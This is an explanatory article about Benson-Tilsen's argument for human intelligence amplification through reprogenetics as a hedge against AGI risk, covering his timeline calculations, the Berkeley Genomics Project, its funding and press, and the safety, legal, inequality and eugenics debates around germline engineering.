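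But a halt to AGI development would be hard to enforce completely. Governments can find the huge data centres that the largest training runs need, but they can hardly detect people developing new theories of intelligence on ordinary computers. Benson-Tilsen's view of how AGI will come about implies that this work matters most in the long run. A pause therefore only delays the danger, and humanity has to use the time to end it. He compares a pause without a plan for doing so to bailing out a boat without patching the hull. If HIA is the only lasting way out, having it a year sooner is worth as much as making the pause last a year longer.

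He also thinks funders neglect slow projects because they decide separately. Suppose they all expect AGI within ten years, and are right to think this likely. Each funds only the few top-ranked projects, all of which would help within ten years. A project that would help in 30 years gets nothing, although the funders would have given it a share of the money if they had planned together. Researchers then stop proposing slow projects because there is no money for them, so funders see no good ones to support. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* he gave this imbalance as his reason for arguing with Demski about timelines.

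The reasoning is sound if extra money for the fast projects achieves less and less, as it usually does in a crowded field, but it does not show what share of funding the slow projects deserve. One reader of the *FAQ* blamed the lack of research on the law and a massive social stigma, and denied that timelines had any effect. Benson-Tilsen answered that tens of people had given him short timelines as a main reason for doubting that reprogenetics would help.

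### Why he prefers reprogenetics

A treatment for adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen says he would work on one if he thought it could arrive within a couple of decades, and would probably drop reprogenetics to join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Without such a programme, he expects adult methods to take decades too.

His main reason is that billions of living people differ in both their genes and their abilities, so researchers can find out which genetic variants go with higher intelligence without experimenting on anyone. No comparable data exist for treatments of the adult brain. A team would spend months or years developing a treatment, give it to a volunteer, and wait perhaps a year for one data point. Volunteers also get better at intelligence tests through practice, and animals are poor substitutes because no measure of animal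 intelligence carries over well to people. Each experiment has to build on the last, so extra money can only partly speed up the research.

Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility of childhood, and the processes that help a growing brain compensate for a genetic change have stopped. The *Overview* lists further obstacles for each method.

| Method | What it involves | Main obstacles, according to Benson-Tilsen |
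|---|---|---|
| Gene editing in adults | Changing gene variants in living brain cells | Delivery is hard, editing damages DNA, and the gain is at most two or three standard deviations |
| Electrical links within a brain | Electrodes that carry signals between distant areas | It probably needs over a million connections, against fewer than 10,000 in 2024, and electrodes kill more neurons than they record |
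| Transplanted neurons | Growing over 100 million neurons and implanting them | The surgery is risky, and nobody can grow neurons of high enough quality |
| Brain emulation | Simulating a scanned brain on a computer | The slower processes in neurons are poorly understood, and partial success could bring AGI closer |

Reprogenetics also has a commercial advantage, because patients and investors have their own reasons to support it. Parents who want to protect their children from disease need almost the same technology, and millions of babies have already been born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Nobody has tested strong reprogenetics from start to finish either, but Benson-Tilsen thinks the natural variation among people makes such a test largely unnecessary.

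That confidence depends on how far the genetic data extend. A polygenic score adds up the small effects of many variants to predict a trait. In 2024 Benson-Tilsen cited scores that explained just over 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, a correlation of about √0.12 ≈ 0.35, which he rounded down to a third. Raising a child's score by ten standard deviations would then raise the expected IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points. He considers this step solved well enough. But he says the data show a linear relation only up to about two standard deviations of the trait, so the 50-point figure is an extrapolation, and he counts the effect of pushing a score very far among the unknowns.

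The second step is to make a cell whose genome has such a score. Clinics can already screen the embryos of an IVF patient and choose the one with the best score, but the best of ten scores on average only about 1.5 standard deviations higher than an embryo picked at random. Benson-Tilsen describes three stronger methods:

- **Editing.** Technicians change many variants in stem cells with CRISPR.
- **Chromosome selection.** They assemble a genome from the chromosomes with the best scores.
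- **Iterated meiotic selection.** They make cells in a dish go through meiosis, the division that shuffles DNA when the body makes eggs and sperm, then combine the best results and repeat.

He estimated that the last of these could deliver more than ten standard deviations of selection in a few months for very roughly $100,000, once someone works out how to induce meiosis in cells that grow in culture.

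The third step is to turn the cell into an egg or sperm that can start a healthy pregnancy, and Benson-Tilsen calls this step the main bottleneck. Chemical marks on DNA help control which genes are active. Natural eggs and sperm acquire the right marks as they form, but a stem cell from a laboratory dish does not have them. Pet cloning shows the danger of getting these marks wrong. Especially in its early days, companies made hundreds of embryos for each success, and many of the animals born had terrible defects. Making eggs and sperm from stem cells, known as in vitro gametogenesis, should correct the marks. Parents would then go through ordinary IVF.

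Polygenic embryo screening, which companies have sold for about five years, is the weakest version of reprogenetics and the only one available for human use. Dave Miller, the host of OPB's *Think Out Loud* (2026), said that researchers and startup founders hope to edit embryos with CRISPR during IVF. In comments on the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen listed full in vitro gametogenesis, chromosome selection and preventing DNA damage in cultured cells among the unsolved problems. He has guessed that with about $200 million to $1 billion, researchers could plausibly make strong reprogenetics technically possible within five or ten years.

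### What ten years would be worth

Benson-Tilsen estimates the value of haste with a hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Suppose that AGI has a 5 per cent hazard rate and kills everyone unless humanity has already found a lasting way to be safe. The chance of getting through 40 years is then 0.95⁴⁰. If work done now makes the world safe in year 40 instead of year 50, it reduces the risk by

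0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.129 − 0.077 ≈ 0.05,

or about 5 percentage points. With a hazard rate of 10 per cent the same calculation gives

0.90⁴⁰ − 0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.015 − 0.005 ≈ 0.01,

or about 1 point. Humanity's chances remain poor in both cases, but in the first they improve by two thirds.

His more detailed 2022 model assumed that nobody could solve alignment for the first 20 years after an amplification method was invented, and that ten successive stages of research would then take an average of two years each. At a 5 per cent hazard rate, having the method in 10 years instead of 20 reduced the risk by 3.2 percentage points. This is less than the 5 points in the simpler example because safety now arrives, on average, around year 50 instead of year 60. Even with his optimistic guess of five or ten years for the technology, the 2022 model puts safety 45 to 50 years away, so the simpler example's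 assumption of year 40 is generous.

He does not repeat this calculation with the forecast he made in 2023. That forecast puts a 40 to 45 per cent probability on AGI arriving over a period of about 45 years, an average of 0.9 to 1 percentage point a year. If year 40 and year 50 both fall within that period, as they do when counted from 2026, finishing in year 40 instead of year 50 reduces the risk by roughly 9 to 10 points. The gain is larger than in his examples because his forecast puts more probability on AGI arriving in those years.

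All these figures are upper limits. They assume that amplification works, that the amplified people then make the world safe, and that effort now brings amplification forward by ten years. If each assumption independently had a 50% chance of being true, the 5 points would fall to about 0.6. The third assumption is the hardest to defend for any single donor, because ten years is a very large speed-up for a technology that other people are already developing. Benson-Tilsen wrote in 2022 that readers might find even five or ten years implausible, and in 2026 he called some of that post's background assumptions "rather questionable". In the model, the plan also has no effect on when AGI arrives, although amplified people might change that date.

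### If AGI comes first

Benson-Tilsen concedes that reprogenetics is almost totally useless if AGI arrives within 15 years. He thinks a child with amplified intelligence could contribute by the age of 15 to 20, since John von Neumann was making significant contributions to mathematics at around 20. But nobody can have such a child yet, and he estimates that the technology will take five or ten years to develop, so the first of these children would start contributing 20 to 30 years from now.

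He replies that if AGI comes in five years and alignment is as hard as he believes, hardly any other plan would succeed either, so people should prepare for the futures in which they can make a difference, including one with a pause. The moderator who selected the *FAQ* for wider attention on the forum LessWrong accepted this argument, even though he thought his own forecast for AGI was earlier than Benson-Tilsen's.

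The hazard-rate examples answer the objection less fully than they seem to. At a rate of 10 per cent, AGI has a 79 per cent chance of arriving within 15 years, which is close to the confidence that Benson-Tilsen disputes, and the gain is still 1 point. But someone who is 95 per cent sure of AGI within ten years has a hazard rate of about 26 per cent, and at that rate the chance of 40 years passing without AGI is less than one in 100,000. Finishing in year 40 would then be worth practically nothing without a pause. Anyone whom the mathematical results of 2026 have made that confident has to base the case for HIA on a pause alone.

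### If smarter people build it sooner

More brilliant people might also bring AGI closer, and Benson-Tilsen lists arguments against his own position in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. HIA would greatly speed up the theoretical work that leads to AGI, which depends heavily on difficult ideas, but it would speed up regulation less, since that depends more on patient explanation and negotiation. Alignment would also benefit less from additional researchers, because those building more capable systems can run many experiments in parallel and combine the results, while alignment researchers have to understand most of the known constraints before they can do anything useful. Even if both kinds of research sped up equally, alignment would still be behind. He doesn't believe all of these arguments, but says that some give him real pause.

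The first point is particularly hard for him to dismiss, because he thinks AGI still requires insights from exceptional thinkers, and HIA would produce more such thinkers. In a rough calculation, humanity would otherwise reach safety in year 50, with a 5 per cent annual hazard rate throughout, while amplified people would start work in year 20 and bring safety forward to year 40. If their presence raised the annual hazard rate to about 7.4 per cent between years 20 and 40, it would cancel the gain.

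His defence in *HIA and X-risk part 1* begins with a reversal test. Few people think that making humanity less intelligent would reduce the risk, and it would be a strange coincidence if the present level were exactly the safest, so raising it probably helps. One objection, which he lists later, is that laws and institutions have adapted to people as they are and might fail to control much cleverer ones. He also argues that more intelligent researchers would more easily see that AGI would kill them, and that AI developers would struggle to keep up their morale if many obviously abler people told them to stop. He admits that very clever people can deceive themselves. Many able people already work at AI companies despite such warnings, which suggests that pay and status can outweigh them.

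Benson-Tilsen also hopes that HIA would weaken the public case for AGI. Companies promise that AGI will bring cures and abundance, and if millions of brilliant people were already providing these, there would be less reason to gamble on it. He expects this effect to be fairly small, because many developers presumably want money, power or status and would find another justification. It would also come late, since investors are paying for AGI now. In March 2026 he still thought HIA would probably be quite helpful on balance, but said he was not sure.

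### Yudkowsky's version of the plan

The first reason Benson-Tilsen gives in *HIA and X-risk part 1* is that HIA is recommended by Yudkowsky, whom he considers the best thinker on reducing the risk from AGI. This will persuade only people who share that opinion. In a discussion of *how to make superbabies*, an essay on genetic enhancement, one critic complained that people deferred to Yudkowsky too much and struggled to name a single major strategic success of his.

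Yudkowsky and Soares give their own reasons in *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the online companion to their book. They think alignment is solvable, but that today's researchers cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only looks right, just as alchemists could not tell that their methods would never make gold. People a step or two beyond Einstein or von Neumann might learn to notice such errors in themselves. Unlike an AI, they would also start with ordinary human motives. Yudkowsky and Soares call augmentation the most promising of several options and want much more investment in it, though they are very uncertain whether it would work.

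They insist, however, that AI companies must shut down first, because augmented researchers would need years or decades and could not win a race against companies building unaligned superintelligence. Benson-Tilsen agrees that stopping AGI comes first. They differ more over who would be amplified. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a team of visibly altruistic people, enhanced slowly and working in a well-designed institution, which would help prevent the amplified people from building AGI themselves. Benson-Tilsen assumes that HIA will be open to everyone, because he thinks that reserving it for the morally good is both impractical and ethically fraught. He therefore has to rely on a ban, good upbringing and the amplified people's own judgement to keep them from making AGI.

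## The Berkeley Genomics Project

The Berkeley Genomics Project is the small organisation through which Benson-Tilsen promotes reprogenetics. Mother Jones dates its founding to late 2024, around the time he left MIRI. Its public work began in 2025, when he set up its website and wrote a book-length survey of technical methods. The project's page on the donation platform Manifund, *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, lists Rachel Reid as a co-founder who concentrates on events. Despite its name, the project has no connection with the University of California, Berkeley.

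### What it does

The project writes technical roadmaps, makes the public case for strong reprogenetics, and tries to bring scientists, entrepreneurs and funders together. It does no laboratory work and does not try to improve DNA sequencing, gene editing or fertility treatment, which universities and companies already work on. Benson-Tilsen thinks the neglected task is to work out how these technologies could combine into strong reprogenetics, which academics tend to avoid because it is speculative and controversial. The project asked donors to pay for up to two years of Benson-Tilsen's salary, research contractors and events.

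The project's main event is the Reproductive Frontiers Summit. The first summit, in June 2025, drew over 100 people, including scientists, entrepreneurs and parents. It followed a smaller conference in April with six speakers. The project scheduled another summit for June 2026 in Berkeley. Some of the talks are not about biotechnology. For example, *Exceptionally Gifted Children*, an article on what such children are like, began as a talk at one of the summits. The project has also started a series of reports on chromosome selection.

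Nobody can yet say whether the project's talks and articles will bring reprogenetics any closer. Benson-Tilsen told donors that if the project failed, the most likely outcome was that nothing especially useful would happen. Events elsewhere may matter far more. In its April 2026 newsletter, the Center for Genetics and Society (2026), an Oakland nonprofit that opposes heritable gene editing, noted that two embryo-editing companies launched in 2025 had already shut down. It also reported a Utah startup's claim that it had grown sperm from testicular stem cells and made embryos with them. Neither event has any known link to the project.

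### Donations and grants

When Benson-Tilsen first appealed for money, he was living on his savings, and he wrote that the minimum amount would let him keep his apartment for another month. Donors have since given enough to keep the project going. Rafe Kennedy, who gave $7,000, guessed on Manifund that sufficiently intelligent people would roughly halve existential risk, if the technology worked and they grew up before AI had determined the future.

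Kennedy also had doubts. Most supporters of germline engineering, meaning genetic changes that children inherit and pass on, want to create people at most slightly more intelligent than anyone who has ever lived. Kennedy thought this limit wise, but feared that such people would help AI developers nearly as much as they helped AI safety. He thought von Neumann had been more intelligent than the founders of the field of AI risk, yet might well have worked on making AI more capable. He also wanted some check that a child would not be unusually cruel or domineering, but recognised that predictors of personality are poor.

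Benson-Tilsen also has some influence over grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), a philanthropic fund concerned with humanity's long-term future. SFF planned to give $2 million to $4 million in 2026 through a special round for "human self-enhancement and empowerment", with applications due by 8 July. Writing as TsviBT (2026), he announced in *SFF's HSEE grant round; human intelligence amplification projects I'd like to see* that he would be one of several recommenders. They evaluate the applications together with the funder and propose who should receive how much, but he has no final say. The whole round would be at most 2 per cent of the funding he thinks strong reprogenetics needs.

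His ideal applicant would explain how some technology could make people geniuses, set out the whole route to it, identify the main obstacles and propose work on one of them. He admits that this is an unrealistic standard. The projects that interest him include:

- **Reprogenetics.** He wants research on the chemical marks in eggs and sperm, on moving and sorting chromosomes, on DNA damage in cultured cells, and on the statistics that link genes to traits.
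- **The brain.** He wants to know what limits its performance and whether people could safely relax limits that evolution set. For example, evolution may have restricted the brain's use of energy, which matters less to people with a steady supply of food.
- **Measurement.** He wants tests that can detect a genuine increase in intelligence.
- **Society.** He wants work on regulation, fraud, access and what the public hopes and fears.

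He is not very interested in methods that could increase intelligence only slightly, and he would not support brain emulation unless he changed his mind about its dangers. He says anyone who develops strong amplification while ignoring its ethics would be defecting against society, and would probably fail for lack of talent, money and legal leeway.

### Disease prevention and AI risk

Benson-Tilsen calls the project's public philosophy "genomic emancipation". His 2025 essay *Genomic emancipation* defines this as making it technically, legally and socially feasible for parents to alter the genes they give their future children. This requires developing the technology and removing undue legal limits and stigma. He argues that since a child cannot choose her own genome, the choice is usually better left to her parents than to chance, a professional committee or the state. He accepts that law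 and professional norms should rule out some choices.

The emphasis varies with the audience. On Manifund he describes reducing existential risk as the project's ultimate goal and the technology as humanity's best hope of producing a generation able to deal with AGI. *Genomic emancipation* opens with disease and children's abilities. It gives health as the first reason for urgency and the need for more brilliant people as the second, citing AI alongside political turmoil and climate change. The Manifund page is public and the essay discusses AI openly, but a reader who knew only the essay could easily miss that AI risk is the reason the project exists.

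The medical case also depends on AGI not arriving soon. Many of the diseases in question appear late in life, so most of the benefit would come 50 or more years after a child's birth. If AGI arrived within two decades and people survived it, medicine might be unrecognizable by then. Benson-Tilsen concedes that AGI could make reprogenetics obsolete in this way, though he thinks it more likely that AGI would kill everyone. Preventing childhood diseases would remain valuable for longer.

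### Press coverage

In August 2025, The Wall Street Journal published a feature on Silicon Valley's interest in having smarter babies, and the project listed the newspaper's coverage in its next update. UC Davis' *Echoes of Eugenics*, an article about a historian's work on embryo screening, compares the feature with a 2012 April Fools' joke in which National Public Radio pretended that a New York preschool was testing applicants' DNA for signs of intelligence.

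A long, sceptical Mother Jones article in April 2026 opened with Benson-Tilsen's change of career. It grouped him with technology billionaires who fund both AI and genetic enhancement, although it did not report that any of them had funded his project. Sam Altman of OpenAI and his husband, for example, are among the backers of Preventive, an embryo-editing company that launched with $30 million.

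Preventive and another company, Manhattan Genomics, have said publicly that they aim only to prevent disease. Jennifer Denbow, who studies reproductive technology at California Polytechnic State University, doubts this because she thinks many of the investors ultimately want to increase intelligence. Fyodor Urnov, a gene-editing researcher at Berkeley, said that the embryo editors' sole purpose was "baby improvement". Benson-Tilsen says openly that he wants more intelligent children, so these suspicions do not apply to him in the same way. Denbow also thinks that attempts to optimise IQ reinforce the false idea that some people are worth more than others, and this objection does apply to him.

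### Safety, effectiveness and the law

Before he founded the project, Benson-Tilsen compiled *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022) as a nearly complete list of the dangers, including those he considered unlikely or fixable. It does not weigh them against the benefits. The project has since published an article on the potential perils of germline engineering. He believes that the likely benefits greatly outweigh these perils, but this belief rests more on his own judgement than on measurement, since in April 2026 he was still inviting research on how severe, likely and preventable they are.

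The best-known danger comes from editing itself. In *The technical risks of human gene editing*, Davies describes two problems that researchers have repeatedly found after using CRISPR: unexpected mutations, and mosaicism, in which only some of an embryo's cells carry the change. Davies was responding to the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. He Jiankui received a three-year prison sentence.

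Editing for intelligence would be far more ambitious. Mother Jones compared it with the treatment of KJ Muldoon, a baby whose doctors altered two of the six billion base pairs in his genome, and only in his liver. A complex trait could require changes at dozens to thousands of places in every cell, and the child's descendants could inherit them. Benson-Tilsen's preferred methods would avoid mosaicism, because technicians could check a cultured cell's DNA before making an egg or sperm from it. The other unsolved problems with cultured cells would remain.

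Critics also doubt that selection for intelligence works. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the company Herasight already predicts embryos' IQ, while its competitor Orchid Health sells only estimates of health risks. Choosing among five embryos would raise IQ by an average of 2.5 points, according to calculations in a 2019 paper in *Cell*. The genetic scores used to predict IQ have improved since then, but even a score that explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ would give only about 4 points, because siblings differ less in their genes than strangers do. Benson-Tilsen agrees that embryo selection has a weak effect.

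He responds to concerns about both safety and effectiveness by arguing that people shouldn't make a baby with an unproven technology, but that the lack of proof is a poor reason not to develop a version that works safely. He adds that society should start with weak versions and watch for problems, because if it waits until the science is far advanced, the first users may be reckless people willing to defy everyone else.

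The advice to go step by step conflicts with his schedule. Some harms would appear at birth, but effects on adult health, personality or the next generation would take decades to show. He also wants the children's own testimony to guide later choices, which they cannot give until they are nearly grown. Waiting for that evidence before each step would delay amplified people well beyond the 20 to 30 years he hopes for, but without it parents would be choosing stronger interventions before knowing how the weaker ones had turned out.

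The law is a more immediate obstacle. Seventy countries categorically ban heritable genome editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *How many countries prohibit heritable genome editing?* (2020). The presenter Grace Won said on the San Francisco radio station KQED that editing an embryo to produce a baby is illegal in the United States, but that a handful of local startups were working towards it anyway. Congress also forbids federal funding for research on embryo editing, so private investors largely decide the direction of the work.

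Benson-Tilsen wants to change these laws through public debate. In *The principle of genomic liberty*, he proposes a parental right as a guide for legislation and would let the state restrict parents' choices only in extreme cases. He accepts that society's refusal may be a very good reason not to use the technology, but he does not see it as a reason to avoid the underlying science or the discussion. On Manifund, he listed continued or tighter regulation among the ways the project could fail.

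### Unequal access

The Center for Genetics and Society warns that heritable editing would create "genetic haves and have-nots". Marcy Darnovsky, its former director, argues that the mere belief that modified children are biologically better would make inequality much worse. This harm could occur even if the technology hardly worked.

Benson-Tilsen answers that health and ability are already unfairly distributed, and that reprogenetics could correct much of this if everyone had access. He also thinks that delay favours the rich, who can get around restrictions and would gain a head start. In a comment on *The principle of genomic liberty*, he suggested that developing the technology in a country as diverse as the United States might help establish the idea that everyone should have it. He added that he might be confused about how culture works, and that his influence would probably be small.

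He lacks a way to pay for universal access. He very roughly estimates that one of the strongest methods would cost $100,000, which most families could not afford. He distrusts the state's involvement in reproduction, but the state is the most obvious source of the money, and it can pay for a service without deciding how parents use it. Israel, for example, covers IVF and genetic testing for up to two live births per family.

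*Mother Jones* asked Benson-Tilsen what would stop billionaire investors from taking over the technology. After a long pause, he said he hadn't thought that much about it. In *Genomic emancipation contra eugenics*, he recommends open science, technology that others can license, and antitrust law. These measures are sensible, but he does not explain who would get them adopted while private investors are paying for the research.

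### Eugenics and parental power

In the first half of the twentieth century, governments in many countries pressured or forced hundreds of thousands of people into sterilisation in the name of eugenics. Benson-Tilsen is not satisfied with the common defence of modern reprogenetics, that nobody would be forced to use it. If a government paid only light-skinned people to have children, it would force nobody and prevent no births, but the policy would still be wrong.

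He thinks the central error is believing that society can decide which traits are good and should then ensure that children have them. He compares this to setting up a ministry to make people say good things. Someone can believe that some statements are better than others and still object to the ministry. Similarly, he thinks some traits are better than others but wants individual parents to choose. He also recommends unbiased genetic counselling and rules against genetic discrimination, because social pressure can restrict choice even without a law.

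This separates his position from state eugenics, but some critics also apply the word to parents who impose their idea of a good trait on their own child, and Darnovsky accuses Silicon Valley startups of "techno-eugenics" for marketing the "best" children. Parents who choose separately may also choose alike, which could change a population as much as a policy would. He himself justifies the project by its benefit to humanity as a whole. He replies that society may hope for such a benefit but may never make anyone have particular genes to obtain it. He concedes that someone with eugenic aims could support many of the same early steps, so observers have reason to ask about motives.

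The philosopher Michael Sandel argues that parents who try to design a child lose their openness to whatever child they get. Jürgen Habermas thought that a child can later reinterpret her upbringing but can never take back a decision about her genes. Benson-Tilsen replies to Sandel that greater abilities would make a child more surprising, and that parents must remember how little they control. He responds to Habermas by proposing to give children a right to learn what their parents chose, and to restrict any choice that such children later condemn. He would also prohibit choices that could leave a child unable to object.

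One commenter on *Genomic emancipation* thought this was too weak. The commenter argued that parents might select for conformity, which would make the child less likely to complain, and that a dictatorship could do the same to a whole generation. The commenter wanted to ban research into the genetics of such traits. Benson-Tilsen first answered that nobody knows how to make a child very obedient and that clinics should refuse to try. After talking with the commenter, he said he would think more about a ban on research into traits that an oppressive regime could exploit.
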